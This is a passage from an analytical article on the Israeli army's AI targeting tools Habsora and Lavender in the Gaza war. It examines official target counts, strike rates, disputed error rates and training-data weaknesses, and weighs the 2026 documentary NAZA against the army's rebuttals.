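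The centre was making about 170 targets a day if the 1,200 came from one week, close to the average of 150 that Ynetnews reported, or about 44 a day if they came from the whole war. The army was attacking more than 400 a day, so by its own figures it was using up targets much faster than the centre was adding them. The officer had told the Jerusalem Post the reverse a few months earlier.

Other official figures make the centre's contribution even less clear. A senior intelligence official told The Jerusalem Post that 90% of the targets hit through the combined work of AI and intelligence staff were being "generated and struck in real-time". If he meant all 11,000 targets in that article, nearly 10,000 were generated during the war. But five months later, the IDF's *32,000 Air Targets Struck* (2024) reported that the army had marked only a little over 3,600 targets through the centre since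 the war began, equal to about 11% of the number it had struck from the air. The army did not define its terms, and it may have counted some targets, such as a rocket crew spotted by a drone, as real-time targets without including them in the centre's total. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the army's publicity or with the claims of critics who credit AI with most of the bombing.

The army has continued to announce large totals. During Israel's 2026 war with Iran, it said military intelligence had identified more than 5,000 new targets since the previous June, according to The Jerusalem Post.

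### Targets struck per day

+972 Magazine compared the first 35 days of the war with four earlier operations in Gaza. Dividing its totals by the number of days gives these rates:

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Targets struck per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 (Cast Lead) | 3,400 | 22 | about 155 |
| 2012 (Pillar of Defense) | about 1,500 | 8 | about 188 |
| 2014 (Protective Edge) | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | about 103 to 122 |
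| 2021 (Guardian of the Walls) | 1,500 | 11 | about 136 |
| 2023 (to 10 November) | 15,000 | 35 | about 429 |

The rate in 2023 was more than twice that of 2012, the fastest of the earlier operations, and roughly four times that of 2014. The army maintained that rate for five weeks, although its officers said they had previously run out of worthwhile targets at less than half that pace.

The counts are rough. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott 2024) cites air force announcements of 800 targets after 20 hours of bombing and 3,600 after 100 hours, or about 36 an hour. The IDF Spokesperson gave a total of 2,687 for the first five days. The 3,600 and 2,687 totals both appear with the same figure of 6,000 bombs, so the army may have counted buildings in one case and separate points of impact in the other. The discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between 2023 and the earlier wars.

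The table cannot show how much of the increase came from Habsora. It counts all strikes, whatever the source of the target, and the rate of strikes also depends on aircraft, bombs, orders and the limits on civilian deaths. In 2021, when the army was already using AI to find targets, it struck fewer per day than in 2012. The rate also fell during the 2023 war, which counts against a simple explanation. Based on the spokesperson's total, the army struck about 537 targets a day in the first five days, when it could still draw on targets prepared before the war, and about 410 a day over the next 30.

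Habsora may have done more to keep the bombing going than to set its initial pace. Two people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that the target bank ran low after the first wave of strikes and that the army used AI to refill it, which let the campaign continue without a break. This account doesn't fully isolate Habsora's effect, because the directorate had been using AI for years and Habsora may also have produced some of the targets in the pre-war bank.

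The army could also get more targets without better software. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, and +972 Magazine pointed out that if the army was willing to kill any of them, the number of possible targets was enormous. Raising the limit on civilian deaths would also have made some existing target files usable. AI made it easier to act on such decisions. On 2 November, The Jerusalem Post gave the example of a vague report that placed a low-level Hamas member near a small "green and orange wall". Before 2019 nobody would have spent time looking for him, but now the unit had the resources. The newspaper presented this move towards junior operatives as a leap forward, but Abraham's sources later described it as a cause of mass killing.

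### Pressure from the government

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu also demanded more targets. After about two days of war, Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, told the cabinet that Israeli aircraft had hit 1,500 targets, as many as in the whole 2021 operation. Netanyahu asked why the number was not 5,000. Halevi said there were not that many approved targets, and Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings and bomb with everything he had. Ben Daniel recounts the exchange from a later report in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. The account of the closed meeting is second-hand, but Halevi's figure fits the air force's announcements from those days.

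If the account is accurate, the prime minister wanted more bombing than the army's list of targets could justify, and Halevi, the army's most senior officer, told him so. Ben Daniel argues that AI helped close this gap within a month. But Halevi objected that he lacked *approved* targets, so the army could have closed part of the gap by approving targets more readily. The army classed almost half of the targets it bombed in the first five days as power targets, which is consistent with an instruction to bring down buildings but does not prove that Halevi followed one. After those five days, the army's total was still below 5,000 on either count.

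## How the report shaped the argument about error rates

Abraham's 2023 article gave readers many reasons to expect mistakes but did not measure how often they occurred. His sources described quick reviews, pressure to produce targets and looser limits on civilian deaths. None of them estimated what share of Habsora's recommendations was wrong, and the army has not published a figure. Critics and defenders have since argued about the system's accuracy without knowing its error rate, and they have often meant different things by "mistake."

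### What counts as an error

A strike on the house of a suspected junior Hamas member could go wrong in at least five ways:

- The man has no link to Hamas, and the house has no other military use.
- The intelligence is out of date. He has left the group, or he has moved and another family lives there.
- He is a member and lives there, but he is out when the bomb hits.
- He is at home, but so are 15 civilians rather than the five in the target file.
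- The file is correct in every detail, and the strike kills him and five civilians, as the army expected. Critics dispute whether killing a junior member could justify those deaths.

Habsora could be at fault if it recommends a house with no military link, or one whose occupants have changed. Even then, the problem may lie in the intelligence rather than the software, since a program that correctly matches a man to an old address has worked as designed. If the operative is absent, the failure is usually in surveillance at the time of the strike. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a separate tool to alert its staff when a marked person enters a given place, and warned that tracking a phone is an unreliable way to track its owner, because people in a war zone may change numbers or devices. The civilian count also came at least partly from other software. If the file is correct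 and the objection is to the five deaths, the responsibility lies with the people who set and applied the army's criteria.

Abraham's article contained evidence of several of these failures, including the strike in Sheikh Radwan on a building whose Hamas resident was away. A system could be right about nearly everyone's membership and still lead to many strikes on homes whose operative was out, so a single error rate would not distinguish errors about membership from errors about who was home.

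### How volume multiplies mistakes

Even without an error rate, it is possible to work out why the number of targets matters. Counting only buildings with no military link as errors, the calculation is:

wrong strikes = recommendations × error rate × share of errors missed by review × share of targets struck

If a hypothetical system has an error rate of 10%, reviewers catch none of its errors, and the army strikes half of the targets, then 50 recommendations a year lead to 2.5 wrong strikes a year (50 × 0.10 × 1 × 0.5). With 100 recommendations a day, the army makes five wrong strikes a day, as many as it would make in two years at the lower volume. The two volumes and the share struck are based on Kochavi's account of the Targets Directorate, but the 10% error rate and the failure to catch any errors are invented.

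The software is equally accurate in both cases. Better review could offset the higher volume, but only if it caught nearly every error. If reviewers caught 80% of the errors, there would still be one wrong strike a day. To keep the total at 2.5 a year with 100 recommendations a day, they could miss only one error in 730. Analysts who have less time for each recommendation will probably miss more, so the testimony about haste is relevant even though we can't calculate an error rate from it.

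The formula assumes that the army strikes wrong targets as often as right ones. Commanders may drop the weakest targets, which would lower the total. The five daily strikes are also not necessarily all due to AI, because without it the army might have bombed other buildings on worse intelligence.

Some evidence suggests that officers did reject targets. Defence sources told Ynetnews that hundreds of potential targets had failed the approval stages over concerns about proportionality or the possible presence of hostages, but gave no total for comparison. The reasons they cited concerned the people near a target, not whether the target was military, so the figure is little help in estimating how many false identifications reviewers caught.

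### The rejected targets the army did not keep

Misztal's think tank, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), found that the training data for the version of Habsora the army used in 2021 lacked examples of what analysts had examined and rejected. The army had kept only examples of what its analysts considered a target.

Suppose analysts examine 1,000 suspicious buildings, confirm 300 as military and reject 700. The 700 are useful for training because they looked like targets and turned out not to be. If the army discards the records of the 700, its engineers can compare the 300 only with buildings that nobody has examined. The program may then learn to find buildings that resemble the 300 without learning what distinguishes them from the 700.

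Positive unlabeled learning, the technique that Human Rights Watch thinks Habsora probably uses, is designed for data that includes known targets but no confirmed non-targets. It generally requires an assumption about how many of the unexamined cases are real targets, and if that number is too high, the program will tend to mark too many buildings. The lack of confirmed non-targets also makes the system harder to test. Engineers can count how many known targets the program finds, but to learn how many of its suggestions are false, they need reliable examples of non-targets or a fresh check of the suggestions.

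If the training data are skewed, a certainty score of 90% may not mean that nine out of ten buildings with that score are military. RUSI argued that analysts and commanders must understand how a model reached its target and its certainty score, and should confirm the target with other intelligence unless the certainty is near 100%.

JINSA, an organisation that supports military cooperation with Israel, identified a specific technical weakness in Habsora. Its finding does not show that the system made many errors in 2023, because the army may have started keeping records of rejected targets by then, and analysts could have caught bad suggestions.

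### Lavender and the 10% figure

Four months after the Habsora article, Abraham (2024) seemed to supply the missing error rate in *'Lavender'*, a report on the army's system for rating people. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of Lavender's results, judged them 90% accurate and given officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists. One source said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male.

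The 90% was the share of people in the sample who were judged to belong to an armed group. The other 10% included people with only a loose connection to one and people with none. If that rate held for all 37,000, Lavender would have wrongly listed about 3,700 people. Abraham did not report how many people on the list the army attacked or killed, so this figure can't be used to estimate deaths. The army's staff presumably checked the sample against the army's own intelligence, so a false report about someone could have misled both the software and the person checking it.

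The error rate could also have changed during the war. According to Human Rights Watch, officers reportedly set the score above which Lavender marks someone as a target. Lowering that score would add people whose data look less like those of known militants, and probably increase the share of mistakes. Human Rights Watch also cited a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, which describes a similar "target machine". The machine's possible grounds for suspicion include belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses, though many civilians change addresses when a war displaces them.

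The 10% figure for Lavender cannot be used as Habsora's error rate, which could be higher or lower, because Lavender rates people and Habsora suggests buildings. If Habsora used Lavender's ratings to recommend homes, which Abraham's 2023 article did not show, it could repeat Lavender's mistakes about people and also get addresses wrong.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems, that criticisms of one system do not always apply to another. But they see some risks in all systems that recommend targets, including biased training data, false positives and users who accept recommendations too readily. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that Habsora shares some of Lavender's weaknesses, but not to assume that it has the same error rate.

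The IDF told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. This directly answers the claim that officers could rely on the list, but it describes what the army's directives required, while Abraham's sources described what officers did. The statement included no accuracy figure to replace the 90%.

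The IDF also denied using AI to pick out militants or to predict who might be one. That is hard to reconcile with the February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI, who described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

### Whether accuracy is the right test

Human Rights Watch thinks a more accurate score would not solve the legal problem. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, while a system like Lavender rates how suspicious everyone in a population is, using patterns in surveillance data that do not correspond to any legal test. The group also doubts the data used to train such systems. In the West Bank, for example, the army has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups", and training a system on labels that broad could spread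 suspicion to people with no role in the fighting. But Human Rights Watch acknowledged that it could not document when or where the army used these tools, or what other intelligence it used with them, so its evidence shows a serious risk without establishing that the tools caused any particular unlawful strike.

Mimran and his colleagues at the Lieber Institute, who reject the "factory" label as a misunderstanding of how armies select targets, would put more weight on what happens after the software recommends a target. They are right that the software's error rate is not the same as the rate of wrong strikes. In the hypothetical example, there would be no wrong strikes if reviewers caught every error. But nobody outside the army knows how many errors its reviewers caught, so the existence of a review does not establish how often strikes were wrong.

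A strike on the wrong target can be lawful if the mistake was honest and reasonable. The IDF told The Guardian that commanders assess proportionality from the information available before an attack, not from its results. An attack that hits the intended person can still be unlawful if the commander expected excessive civilian harm.

Ben Daniel goes further in his November 2026 essay, arguing that "accuracy is not the same as restraint". As Israeli bombs became more precise, he writes, they killed more people who were not the intended targets, because precision became an argument for using more force. He thinks AI has the same effect. Under the laws of war, attacks are assessed one at a time, so an army could approve each strike individually and still kill civilians on an enormous scale.

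In the earlier example, the hypothetical army strikes 50 targets a day, of which five are wrong and 45 are right. If every strike kills four bystanders, the wrong strikes kill 20 and the correct ones kill 180. Perfect software would prevent those 20 deaths. But if commanders then doubled the number of strikes to 100 a day because they trusted the software, 400 bystanders would die each day even though every target was correct.

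Ben Daniel's argument therefore doesn't depend on any error rate. A defender of the army could reply that a large armed force hidden in a crowded city may present thousands of lawful targets, and that the law sets no limit on the total number of civilian deaths. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* (2026) also calls the proportionality calculation "highly elastic" and notes that the law does not require fewer civilian than combatant deaths. The disagreement is then about how much military value the army may assign to killing a junior operative, which no test of Habsora could resolve.

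His claim that the mass killing of junior operatives and their families "was possible only through the massive use of AI" is harder to support. According to the army's figures, its targets centre produced only a small share of the targets the army struck, and commanders could have accepted more civilian deaths without any new software.

### *NAZA* and the replies to it

The argument revived in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 anonymous soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. In *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, Balmer (2026) quoted one officer who described "mass killing on an industrial scale".

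The directors Abraham and Szor (2026) wrote in *‘NAZA’* that their film is about orders and policies, "not deviations from them". One officer told them that in hundreds of cases he cleared a bombing knowing that a family was at home, sometimes after hearing a television or a crying baby. If he is right, the army had not miscounted or overlooked these people. The directors also wrote that the intended target was absent in many cases, but did not say how many.

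According to the trade magazine Screen Daily, the film states that the army considered a "15% error rate" acceptable. Abraham told the magazine that this was not the issue, because the army had killed civilians "with full knowledge". The magazine did not explain what counted as an error or which system the figure described. The figure is also the rate the army would tolerate, not a measured rate. It therefore does not show that Lavender's accuracy had worsened from the earlier 10%, and it provides no error rate for Habsora.

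*NAZA* is not entirely independent of Abraham's earlier work either. He and Szor said they had already published some of the soldiers' testimony in their investigative articles, so the film and those articles may sometimes agree because they quote the same soldier.

The IDF rejected the allegations the day after the premiere, saying that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had taken part in the events they described. It said that only humans selected targets and approved strikes. A military official later told the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS that targeting has seven stages and that the analyst's work is only the first. The later stages include approvals and a legal review. Operational staff also plan the weapon and timing, someone checks new intelligence just before the strike, and a separate unit assesses the results.

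The official said that all the witnesses had worked in the first stage. An analyst might remember a high estimate of civilian deaths without knowing that planners later chose a different weapon or that residents had left. The objection is fair for any witness who saw only the early work. But the official had not seen the full film, and his account of the stages does not show how carefully staff carried them out during the heaviest bombing.

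The army followed with a seven-point rebuttal on 1 October. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes it as saying that AI "has never independently selected targets". Abraham's 2023 article had described recommendations that a person checked, so this statement does not contradict it.

The army also denied approving any strike in which it expected anything close to 500 civilian deaths, and denied that its directives automatically allowed 20 deaths for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. The official thought the witness had confused permission to kill that many civilians with a threshold above which a more senior officer must approve the strike. The IDF had given The New York Times a similar explanation about the first weeks of the war.

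In i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the army complained that the film's claims could not be checked because it gave no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes, and that the directors had not put their allegations to the army before release. Shapiro (2026), in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, reports that the army also objected that the film left out the planners, lawyers and commanders who handle the later stages.

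The Guardian, which produced the film, disputed much of this. Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film* (2026) carried its statement about the scale of the research, and the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported that the Guardian said it was false to describe the witnesses as junior officers. The Guardian also said that it had compared the witnesses' accounts with leaked classified documents and investigations of individual strikes, and that some witnesses had taken part in several stages, including the final approval of strikes. If so, the army's main objection fails for those witnesses. But because they are anonymous, viewers cannot easily tell which of them saw the final decisions.

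The army accepts that its staff can make mistakes. The Jerusalem Post reported that it acknowledged more can happen in operations such as the June 2024 rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani, when people had very little time to understand their surroundings. Critics of the quick target reviews make the same argument about time, although that operation was a rescue under fire rather than a review of a building in the target bank.

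The Guardian put the documentary *NAZA* online on 7 December 2026. That day, i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026) reported that the army had still not released the number of civilians and combatants killed in the disputed strikes, or said how often its officers had overruled recommendations from AI tools.
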